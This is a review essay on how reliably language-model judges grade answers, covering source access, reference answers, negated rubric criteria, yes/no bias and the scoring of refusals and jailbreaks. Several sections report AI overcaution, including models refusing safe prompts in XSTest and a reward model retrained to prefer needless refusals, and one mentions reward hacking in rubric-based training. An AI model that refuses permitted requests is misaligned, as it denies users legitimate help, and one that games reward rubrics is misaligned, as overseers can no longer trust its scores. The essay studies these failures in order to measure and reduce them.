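Showing a judge the same answer with and without its source helps distinguish reading errors from missing knowledge. If the judge catches an error only when given the source, it probably lacked the fact or failed to recall it. If it misses the error even with the source, it failed to compare two texts in its prompt.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, made this comparison with three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Language models had made most of the errors on their own, and people had marked them, so the errors are more varied than reversals. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system answered that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. After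 seeing the passages, it objected that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The three judges had to decide whether a document supported each of 1,100 human-labeled claims. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing gives 0.5.

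A more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source document. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the three judges' scores without the source differed by at most 0.022. On a separate set of answers with marked errors, the best judge without the source had an F1 score of 0.217, compared with 0.336 for the worst judge with it. Three judges are too few to show that no model could know enough to do without the source. However, some of the claims depend on what a particular document says, so a judge can't check them from general knowledge.

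Without a source, judges tended to object too much. They flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that contained no errors, compared with 25% to 57% when they had the source. A judge that finds fault with most of a correct answer has little room to score the reversed version lower, so the gap between the two scores can be small even if the judge also objects to the reversed sentence.

Checking an answer for internal contradictions was no substitute for checking it against the source. When Kumar and colleagues added a contradiction check to a judge that saw only the answer, the share of marked errors it found fell from 65% to 30%, while its false alarms fell by about two thirds. Most of the answers were wrong but internally consistent. In the ibuprofen example, the check could catch the version that recommends the combination "because together they raise the risk of bleeding", but it would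 pass the coherent version, which says "lower" instead of "raise".

The judge found 90.8% of marked errors when given only the three source sentences closest to each claim (about 11% of the text), compared with 92.7% when given the full source. It raised slightly more false alarms with the shorter text. Hiding the right source among up to ten irrelevant documents lowered detection by 2 to 5 points. Replacing the right source with one for a different question made the judge flag more text in general, and it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 with the right source and 12.4 with no source.

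Judges may also lack the same facts that the model lacked when it wrote the answer, a possibility that Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) raise in *Beyond Math and Code*. Shared gaps in knowledge were the likely reason that reward models struggled with natural errors in RewardBench 2.

Fan and colleagues score each sentence by how often its subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's knowledge. In a sample of 700 sentences, 24% were correct when the two never appeared together and 81% when they did so at least 20 times. The method takes little compute, and it improved factual accuracy when used in training alongside a check of the final answer. But it ignores the relation between subject and object, so "ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" and "ibuprofen is not safe with warfarin" would normally get the same score. An outside source of facts therefore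 helps with reversals only if the scorer compares the answer's claims with those in the source.

### Errors that judges miss with the source in view

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, measured how often recent judges miss a contradiction even when they have the source. They started with 300 questions and the passages that answered them. For each question, a language model picked one claim from the passages and rewrote every passage that supported it. Some edits altered a number, such as turning a 48% rise in attendance into a 35% rise. Others reversed a relation, such as changing a court verdict for the defendant into one for the plaintiff.

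GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered the questions from the altered passages. The same three models judged every answer against the original passages, without being told about the edits. Because the answering model writes the whole answer around the false claim, there is no awkward sentence to reveal the error, as there can be in most edited pairs.

On the 275 questions whose edits passed every check, the judges caught 78% to 91% of the answers that contained the false claim, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the answer. When they flagged an answer, they cited an altered passage at least 94% of the time, so they were usually finding the right contradiction. Judges were about as good at catching errors in their own model's answers as in other models' answers. The estimated difference was half a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

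These judges missed about one in six false answers, even though the prompt included the passage that contradicted them. The real rate may be somewhat lower, because a human reviewer checked nine of the misses and judged that three of the answers had not really adopted the false claim.

Detection fell from 85% to 67% when an answer gave both the false claim and the true one. This is surprising if contradictions make errors easier to notice. A judge might have found support for the true claim and accepted the whole answer, or the labels may have been less accurate for these mixed answers. The reviewer did not look at any of the mixed answers.

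The 275 questions include 15 edits to negation or modality (such as "may" and "must") and 21 reversed relations, but Selvam and Ghosh report no separate detection rates for them. They also did not test judges without the source, so their figures show how often judges fail when they have the source but not how much it helped. Even so, the results make it unlikely that missing knowledge explains every failure to notice a reversal.

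### Rubrics and reference answers

Many graders work from a rubric, a reference answer or both. To separate their effects, Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 grade the same answers to 12 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Each model, at each of three levels of reasoning effort, graded the answers with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither.

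Lin measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. The correlation was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone. Without either, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

Removing the official answer mattered most on questions that a judge could not work out for itself. The gap between the scores of better and worse answers did not change on one maths question and one civics question, but it shrank to about a third of its former size on questions where the judge needed the official answer. Reversing an answer's meaning on such a question would probably lower its score only slightly, because judges without the official answer already gave good and bad answers similar scores.

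More reasoning made little difference when the judges had the official answer, but it helped somewhat when they did not. With the full rubric, much stronger judges (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5) gave almost the same scores as the cheaper ones. These results again suggest that the official answer gave the judges information they could not reliably produce themselves.

Lin did not edit any answers, and no human graded them, so the judges could agree and still be wrong. The judges passed two basic checks, giving blank sheets zero and official answers 99% of full marks on average. The finding about rubrics also agrees with the FBI results, where a reference answer helped GPT-4-turbo detect negated facts but a general rubric did not, since a rubric can require accuracy without including the correct facts.

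A reference can make a judge less accurate when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues compared sources and references on sentences from news summaries and on factual questions with one correct answer. The table gives balanced accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was always given the question as well on the factual questions.

| What the judge saw besides the answer | News summaries | Questions with one answer |
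|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference answer | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For the news summaries, the reference was another correct summary of the same article. When the judge had this reference along with the article, it found 93% of the errors, up from 84%, but it also flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31%. A short summary leaves out most of the article, and the judge apparently treated anything missing from the reference as an error. With the reference, it would have caught more reversals but also marked down many of the correct originals.

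On questions with one answer, the judge did better with the reference than with the source. Part of that advantage is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference, but the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers, 88% compared with 85%. The ibuprofen warning falls between these cases. With "do not combine them" as the reference, a judge can tell whether the advice is right, but it should not deduct marks from an answer for adding a true explanation of why.

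### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference answer helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do so by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, the reference might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative, or to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The judge then graded one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. It was instructed to grade against the reference it had, so replacing the reference reversed the correct verdict on each answer.

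Thirteen judges graded answers from four sets of questions. The table shows accuracy for five of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions where most judges did worst. For these results, the replacements were drawn at random from other answers of the same type.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
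| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B scored close to that. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the replacement reference. Llama 3.3 70B scored below 50%, so it must also have accepted the original answer in at least 28% of cases, even though that answer did not match the reference in its prompt. The reward model that Zahraei and colleagues tested behaved similarly when it preferred known facts to a source that contradicted them.

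Plausible replacements reduced accuracy less. With them, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell by 22.0 points instead of 48.7. Larger models were not consistently better, and Lee and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving examples and writing more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B did far better than the ordinary one, so the problem may be much smaller in current reasoning models.

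These tests used false references, and resisting one is arguably sensible, even if it breaks the judge's instructions. When people grade for accuracy, the more important case is one where the reference is correct and the judge is wrong. For example, if a judge would otherwise wrongly treat low-dose paracetamol as dangerous with warfarin, a reference that lists the combination as safe will help only if the judge follows it.

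One of Lee and colleagues' experiments bears on this, although they designed it for another purpose. They took questions that a judge had answered differently from the original reference and replaced the reference with the judge's own answer. The judges were about equally accurate with either reference. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that judges grade well when the reference matches their own answers. But it also means that the judges in this experiment graded about as well when the reference contradicted their answers.

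The likely reason is that a judge often has low confidence in its wrong answers, so a reference can easily override them. The judges had much more trouble with science facts they had learned well. If this explanation is right, a reference should fill most gaps in a judge's knowledge but may fail against a popular misconception that the judge has learned as firmly as a fact.

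## Negation in the grading question or criterion

Negation can also affect a grade when the question put to the judge changes but the answer doesn't. If "Is this answer harmful?" becomes "Is this answer harmless?", the judge should reverse its yes or no, because its assessment of the answer should stay the same.

| | "Is it harmless?" Yes | "Is it harmless?" No |
|---|---|---|
| **"Is it harmful?" Yes** | Contradiction: agrees with both | Coherent: the answer is harmful |
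| **"Is it harmful?" No** | Coherent: the answer is harmless | Contradiction: rejects both |

When a judge's verdicts under the two wordings contradict each other, one of them must be wrong, whatever the answer says. If a judge contradicts itself on 10% of answers, at least 5% of its verdicts across the two wordings are wrong. Calculating this minimum doesn't require labeled answers. The true error rate may be higher, because a judge can also call a dangerous answer harmless under both wordings.

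The two questions have to be true opposites, such as "Is it harmful?" and "Is it not harmful?" If the second question were "Is it harmless?", a judge could reasonably say no to both, because an answer with a slight risk might be neither harmful nor quite harmless.

### Fourteen judges asked both ways

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 14 judges and four tasks. The judges decided whether an answer was truthful, whether a response gave usable help toward a prohibited goal (a successful jailbreak), whether a text was toxic, and whether a sentence was grammatical. The jailbreak task had 300 items, and the others had 1,000 each. The judges reasoned step by step before answering.

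Inconsistency is the share of items on which a judge gave the same answer to both wordings. A judge that guessed at random would score 50%. The last column measures how far a judge leaned toward "yes" across both wordings, and negative values mean it leaned toward "no".

| Judge | Truth | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Lean toward "yes" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% | +0.2 |
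| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% | −1.4 |

All four LLaMA models leaned toward agreement, all four OpenAI models leaned toward rejection, and the Qwen models were mixed. These leanings were small except in Qwen 2.5 3B. A model with almost no lean can still be inconsistent. LLaMA 3.2 1B contradicted itself on two thirds of items, but it agreed with both wordings about as often as it rejected both.

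Larger judges were usually more consistent, but an average can hide a severe failure on one task. Qwen 2.5 14B gave contradictory answers on 70.9% of the toxicity items, compared with 5.7% for the smaller 7B version. Anyone using a judge should therefore test it on their own task and prompt.

For the best judges, some of the remaining 6% may be ordinary variation, because a judge can also change its answer when asked the same question twice. Hwang and colleagues' measure does not subtract this variation. The newest judge they tested is GPT-5, so current models may do better.

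### Judges of images

*NegT2IBench* includes a similar test of eight models that answer questions about images. The 600 images came from prompts such as "a non-wooden bench". Each model first answered "Is the bench wooden?", where "no" meant that the image followed the prompt, and then "Is the bench non-wooden?", where "yes" meant the same. The questions about other parts of the image did not change.

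Agreement with human annotators, measured as Cohen's κ multiplied by 100, fell for all eight judges. On this scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The six instruction-tuned judges lost between 7.8 and 18.8 points. The flip rate in the table is the share of negated requirements on which the judge's answer changed with the wording, and it should be 100%. A violation occurs when the image shows what the prompt forbids.

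| Judge | Loss of agreement | Flip rate | Violations caught, positive wording | Violations caught, negated wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8 | 77.5% | 80.0% | 57.6% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 16.9 | 51.1% | 88.0% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.6 | 62.1% | 84.0% | 36.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 18.8 | 58.9% | 86.8% | 57.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 17.9 | 46.7% | 89.6% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.5 | 40.7% | 51.2% | 95.6% |

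Five of the six models caught far fewer violations under the negated wording, because they often answered "yes" to questions such as whether a wooden bench was non-wooden. Qwen2.5-VL-7B usually answered "no" whether or not the image met the requirement, so it caught nearly all the violations but accepted only 26.4% of the requirements that the image had met.

The human annotators saw only the positive wording, yet all three agreed on just 70.2% of the requirements that a prompt had negated, compared with 88.3% of the others. Those parts of the images were evidently harder to judge. But this difficulty can't explain the drop between wordings, since the images were the same.

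These are all open vision models with at most 38 billion parameters, so the size of the loss probably doesn't carry over to text judges. GPT-5 changed its answer on about 94% of Hwang and colleagues' text items, well above the 77.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The type of error does carry over, since only the text of the question changed and the text judges also sometimes repeated their answer when they should have reversed it.

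### A preference for one word, or a failure to use the evidence

A judge may say "yes" to both questions because it favors the word "yes", or because it can't tell harmful answers from harmless ones. Suppose its log-odds of saying "yes" are

e + k for "Is it harmful?" and −e + k for "Is it harmless?",

where e is the evidence of harm it has picked up and k is its preference for "yes". With e = 1 and k = 2, the log-odds are 3 and 1, so it says "yes" to both, with probabilities of 95% and 73%. But half the difference between the log-odds is 1, which recovers e and correctly points to harm. If e is zero for every answer, no correction will help.

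Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measure the two problems separately. Their task is deciding whether to use a tool, not grading. A question might describe a very dry room and ask whether using a humidifier is a wise choice. A rule computes an evidence score, ΔU, for how much closer the tool brings the room to normal. It is +2 for the humidifier in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. They then fit

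P(yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ)).

The slope a is the model's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its answers depend on the evidence. The threshold τ is the evidence score at which the model answers "yes" half the time, so when τ is high, it takes strong evidence for the model to approve the tool more often than not.

That reluctance could be a mere preference for the word "no". To find out, Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" approves of the tool. A preference for "no" raises the threshold for approval under the first wording and lowers it under the second:

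τ(wise) = τ_d + b and τ(mistake) = τ_d − b.

Half the sum of the two thresholds gives τ_d, the threshold on the evidence itself. Half the difference gives b, the preference for "no".

For Qwen3.5-27B, the threshold was 3.07 with the original wording and averaged about −3.41 across three reversed wordings. This gives τ_d = −0.17 and b = 3.24, so its apparent caution was almost entirely a preference for "no". For phi-4, the thresholds were 1.45 and about 2.93, which gives τ_d = 2.19 and b = −0.74, so it did require more evidence and slightly preferred "yes".

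In four of the 16 models tested this way (three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B), the apparent reluctance was mostly a preference for the word "no". The other twelve were still reluctant after the correction. Thresholds beyond 3 lie outside the range of the evidence scores, so only their direction is reliable. As a check, Dong and colleagues applied the method to a model that outputs a probability instead of a word, and so cannot have a word preference. Its b was −0.20, with an uncertainty of 0.24, so the method did not detect one.

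Researchers could apply the same method to a judge if they had answers of known severity, such as medical answers with zero to three dangerous errors. The method would also help interpret Hwang and colleagues' results, because a count of "yes" answers can't separate a tendency to agree from a bias toward the word "yes". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates these two tendencies, as well as the effects of an option's position and label.

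### Why penalty items invite the same mistake

Many graders now use a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points, so a verdict of "met" on one of these counts against the answer.

Suppose the criterion is "Recommends combining ibuprofen with warfarin", with −8 points. The sound warning does not meet it and loses nothing, while the reversed answer meets it and loses 8, so the margin is 8. A judge that treats "met" as a mark of approval marks the warning as met and the reversed answer as not met, so the margin is −8. Such a judge makes this error more reliably the better it understands the two answers.

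Some penalty items contain a second negation. The rubric-writing prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) requires every pitfall to begin with either "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and gives it −1 or −2 points. If the criterion is "Does not mention the bleeding risk", the correct verdict for an answer that mentions the risk is "not met", and the answer loses no points. The judge has to combine what the answer says, the "not" in the criterion and the fact that meeting the criterion loses points.

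Grading prompts now carry long explanations to prevent this mistake:

- Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, a set of about 110,000 questions with rubrics, use the example of an assistant that correctly says smoking is bad. The criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information", and their prompt explains that the right verdict is false.
- Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexRubric*, a Chinese legal benchmark with items worth −10 to 10 points, give two such examples and then several more paragraphs of explanation. Their prompt also tells the judge whether the current item is negative.
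- The prompt in *MetaRubric* (2026) states that when an undesirable behavior is present, the judge should return "true".

These explanations suggest that the developers had seen judges make the mistake or expected them to, but they don't show how often it happens. Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from training a 14-billion-parameter model with rubric scores as the reward. The model scored 66.2 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when the rubrics had only positive criteria, and 63.2 when they also included penalties. On another medical test, the scores were 75.3 and 74.2. They attribute the lower scores to the grader's low accuracy on negative criteria. That is plausible, but penalties also change which answers earn the most reward, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

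Dropping penalties also has a drawback, because with only positive criteria the reversed ibuprofen answer could still earn points for naming both drugs and discussing bleeding. In the rubrics examined in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), criteria that reward an answer for containing something carry 90.2% of the weight, while those that reward it for avoiding something carry only 8.6%. Training greatly improved results on the first kind, but results on the second stayed flat or declined.

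### Positive wording

The simplest remedy is to remove negation from what the judge reads. A prompt in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) rewrites criteria so that meeting each one is always good, but this removes negation from some criteria and adds it to others. "Fails to mention the recommended dose range" becomes "Mentions the recommended dose range", while "Recommends an unsafe treatment" becomes "Does not recommend an unsafe treatment". *V-Rubrics* (2026) also words its pitfalls as things to avoid, so that a higher value always means a better answer.

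For harmful content, it is probably better to keep the affirmative wording and let a program handle the sign. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) has the judge report only whether a pitfall is present or not present, and a program then turns "present" into a zero. The best wording therefore depends on the fault:

| Fault | Wording to avoid | Better wording | Points, added by a program |
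|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the bleeding risk | "Does not mention the bleeding risk" | "Mentions the bleeding risk" | +2 if present |
| Recommends the combination | "Does not recommend combining the drugs" | "Recommends combining the drugs" | −8 if present |

Replacing a 2-point deduction for leaving something out with a 2-point reward for including it raises every answer's total by 2, so the ranking stays the same. Normalised scores can still change. For example, Chen and colleagues divide by the total of the positive points, which the new item would increase.

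Developers should check reworded criteria against human grades, because agreement among AI judges can be misleading. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model clarify the criteria on which five recent judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with human experts. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

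### Asking both ways

A judge can also answer both the positive and the reversed question. If the two verdicts conflict, a person can review the graded answer. If the judge gives probabilities, taking half the difference between the log-odds for the two questions cancels a constant preference for one word.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested a version of this for numerical grades. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5, and left the criteria alone. Subtracting the new grade from 6 should give the old one. To allow for random variation, they also graded everything twice on the normal scale and computed

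Δ = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run.

Across seven judges and five benchmarks, Δ exceeded Kim and colleagues' threshold of 0.02 in 30 of 35 combinations. On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 matched their normal grades on the reversed scale about equally often, 80.8% and 81.9% of the time. But when they graded on the normal scale again, Gemma reproduced its grades 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%, so reversing the scale lowered Gemma's match rate about four times as much as GPT-5.4's. Kim and colleagues recommend averaging the two directions and found that this did not reduce agreement with human judgments.

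Averaging is less attractive when the judge handles one wording much worse. Qwen3-VL-8B caught 84.0% of violations with positive questions and 36.4% with negated ones, so weighting both equally could make its verdicts worse. It makes more sense to grade such a judge's answers with the positive wording and use the negated one only to look for contradictions.

A third option is to replace "yes" and "no" with other labels. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt for classifying a contract clause as "Valid" or "Void". This avoids bias toward "yes" or "no", but the judge may still favor whichever label comes first.

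### Typed requirements

*NegT2IBench*'s own scorer uses no questions, so rewording can't affect its results. It stores each requirement as an object, an attribute or relation, and whether it must or must not hold. For a bench that must not be wooden, vision software checks whether the bench is there and whether it is wooden, and a fixed rule then applies the "must not". The scorer's agreement with people was 72.0, higher than any judge's with negated wording (at most 66.5) but slightly below the 74.3 that Qwen3-VL-32B reached with positive questions.

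A text grader could store "ibuprofen, combine with, warfarin: must not recommend" in the same way. A judge would report whether the answer recommends the combination, advises against it or does neither, and a program would assign the points. This removes the negation from the criterion, but the judge still has to notice the "not" in an answer that says "you should not combine".

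## Grading refusals, compliance and agent behaviour

"I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" differ by one contraction, and much of AI safety testing depends on telling them apart. Testers send a model harmful requests to measure how often it complies, or harmless requests to measure how often it refuses. They usually use an automatic scorer to count these responses.

In practice, a scorer rarely has to detect the "not" in a refusal. Refusals tend to open with an apology, use a few stock phrases and stop after a sentence or two, while compliant answers run for paragraphs. A scorer that uses only these signs will usually be right. It goes wrong when the signs don't match the content, as when a model apologises and then answers the question anyway.

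### Reversing the request

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a contrast set with edits to the request instead of the answer. It has 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, and minimal edits turn these into 200 unsafe prompts. For example, "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) becomes "kill a person". Other safe prompts involve figures of speech, video games or historical events.

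A model should answer the safe prompts and refuse the unsafe ones. Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts, but it fully refused 38% of the safe ones and partly refused another 21.6%. An early Mistral 7B model fully refused 0.8% of the safe prompts but only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues think that models like Llama 2 had learned to react to words such as "kill" regardless of what the rest of the sentence meant.

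Matched requests could also test whether scorers take the question into account. The reply "I can't help with that" should score high after the question about killing a person and low after the question about Python, but a scorer that ignores the question would give it the same score both times. This is a realistic worry, since Xu and colleagues found that removing the question from a maths problem barely changed reward models' scores.

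### Recognising a refusal

Röttger and colleagues labelled every response by hand and then tried two automatic graders. One counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The other, GPT-4, sorted responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The table shows the share of responses each method counted as full or partial refusals.

| Responses | Human labels | Stock phrases | GPT-4 |
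|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with system prompt, safe requests | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4, safe requests | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2 without system prompt, unsafe requests | 100% | 95.5% | 73.0% |
| Mistral 7B with safety prompt, unsafe requests | 96.5% | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B without safety prompt, unsafe requests | 36.0% | 7.5% | 27.5% |

Phrase matching missed refusals with unusual wording, and it counted advice about a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". GPT-4 missed more than a quarter of Llama 2's refusals of unsafe requests and hardly ever recognised a partial refusal.

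Newer judges recognise plain refusals well. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B correctly classified 118 of 120 responses, half of them refusals. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used three judges to check translations and summaries. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was about 0.98 on refusals but only 0.75 to 0.80 on whether a completed task came with a disclaimer.

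Mixed answers are harder to grade because the grader needs a rule for them. The Llama judge that got 118 of 120 right also counted an answer as compliant if it refused and then offered generic suggestions. That made it unsuitable for measuring needless refusals, and a stricter prompt matched human labels better. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by substantive instructions as compliance. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) has its judge count a response as a refusal only if the model declines and does not deliver the content. To apply either rule, a judge has to read past the opening words and check what the answer provides.

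AI judges sometimes refuse to grade a response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to grade 34 of the 800 responses in *SomaliBench Eval*, and an author who speaks Somali labelled those by hand. In XSTest, GPT-4 declined to classify 11 of Mistral's responses, including instructions for murder, and Röttger and colleagues counted them as full compliance. A program that recorded missing grades as "safe" would mislabel the most dangerous answers.

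### How an apology changes the verdict

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured how much refusal wording affects a safety verdict when the content stays the same. The test used 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child abuse. Eleven judges, all released by 2024, decided which answer in each pair was safer or declared a tie.

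In one test, the judges compared each answer with a copy that began with an apology and a statement of refusal. The copy still contained the whole original answer, so the right verdict was a tie. The net preference in the table is the percentage of comparisons the copy won minus the percentage it lost. In the other test, which was closer to normal use, the judges compared answers from two different models before and after the researchers added the apology to every answer from one of them. The last column shows how much that model's win rate changed. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran both tests with the answers in both orders and averaged the results.

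| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

Nine of the 11 judges preferred the apologetic copy. The figure of 97 shows that GPT-4 Turbo's preference was consistent but does not show that it was strong, because a very slight preference is enough to decide a comparison between two nearly identical texts. The win rates are a better measure of strength, since in those comparisons the apology had to compete with real differences between answers. A shift of 15 points is large enough to change which of two similar models looks safer.

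These results also affect how to interpret tests that turn compliance into refusal. If a judge's safety score rises after such an edit, the cause may be the removal of the harmful content or the added apology. To distinguish the two, a test can add the apology but keep the harmful content, much as replacing a word with its negated antonym adds "not" but keeps the meaning.

The judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs. Larger models usually agreed more often, but they were not consistently less sensitive to apologies. If most safe answers in a dataset contain an apology, a judge can agree with people by favouring answers that apologise. A majority vote of three judges, chosen partly because their biases pointed in different directions, reduced the problem but did not remove it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges whether an answer contains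 something specific, such as misinformation, rather than which answer is safer.

More recent judges also seem to depend heavily on what they learned about safety in training. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 such judges altered safety policies, such as one that no longer treated sexual content as unsafe. The judges rarely changed their verdicts when a policy departed from their usual standard. They were better at using new facts. On 194 prompts with recent slang or events, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06. Reversing the rule in a judge's prompt may therefore have less effect than explaining what the request means.

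### Short refusals and long answers

Length is another cue a scorer can use in place of content. *RM-Bench* includes 157 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. In *Patterning in Practice*, style affected the unmodified Gemma 2 reward model's verdicts even on the basic question of whether a response had helped. The reward model correctly preferred a full answer to a refusal in 96.3% of comparisons on the easy split, where the full answer had the richer style, and in 74.9% on the hard split, where the refusal did.

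The researchers then tried to weaken the model's general preference for long, formatted answers. They gave each of 74,508 training pairs a weight, chosen to lower the model's accuracy on the easy split and raise it on the hard split, and retrained the model. Across all of RM-Bench, accuracy on the hard split rose by 14.2 points. But on the harmless prompts that sound alarming, accuracy on the easy split fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, which is close to chance.

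To find the cause, the researchers looked for training pairs with the same pattern, in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred answer had more than twice as many words. They found 2,112, nearly all from a part of the data about harmless requests with suspicious wording. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. The weight was negative for 27% of them, and the researchers handled negative weights by swapping the labels, so those pairs trained the model to prefer the needless refusal.

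They tested this explanation by resetting the weights of these 2,112 pairs to 1, keeping the other weights unchanged, and retraining. Averaged over five runs, the loss shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the gain on the hard split stayed about the same, at 14.6 points. Less than 3% of the training data therefore accounted for about 70% of the loss.

Length explains only part of the low weights. Pairs with a similar imbalance in length but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56, so length accounts for about 60% of the difference and something specific to refusals accounts for the rest. The experiment is strong evidence about which training pairs mattered, but weaker evidence about how the original model recognised a refusal, because a model could learn from those pairs both that longer answers are better and that needless refusals are bad.

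Setting separate targets for each kind of RM-Bench item also avoided most of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy on the same comparisons fell by only 1.7 points, but the gain on the hard split was smaller (10.2 points) and the loss on RewardBench 2 was larger (4.3 points instead of 1.4). When testing a scorer, it helps to include long refusals and short helpful answers so that length does not reveal the label.

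### Label flips in the Judge Reliability Harness

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether safety judges change their verdict when the content changes. Their tool, from the research organisation RAND, includes a "label flip" test, in which a language model rewrites a response so that the correct grade reverses but the topic and overall structure stay the same. The rewrite is a much larger change than deleting a "not". Other tests change the spacing or indentation, paraphrase the response, make it longer or shorter, or repeat it unchanged.

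They tried the tool on four benchmarks:

- FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety (ten items).
- HarmBench covers harmful content more broadly (ten items).
- PERSUADE has school essays graded from 1 to 6 (ten items, with no label flips).
- AgentHarm has transcripts of agents that received harmful tasks (sixteen items).

The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet, whose scores often contradicted its written reasoning. The table gives the average share of correct grades on the two benchmarks with yes-or-no safety verdicts.

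| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Response repeated unchanged | 83.3% | 68.2% |
| Changed spacing or indentation (three tests) | 72.5% to 82.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% |
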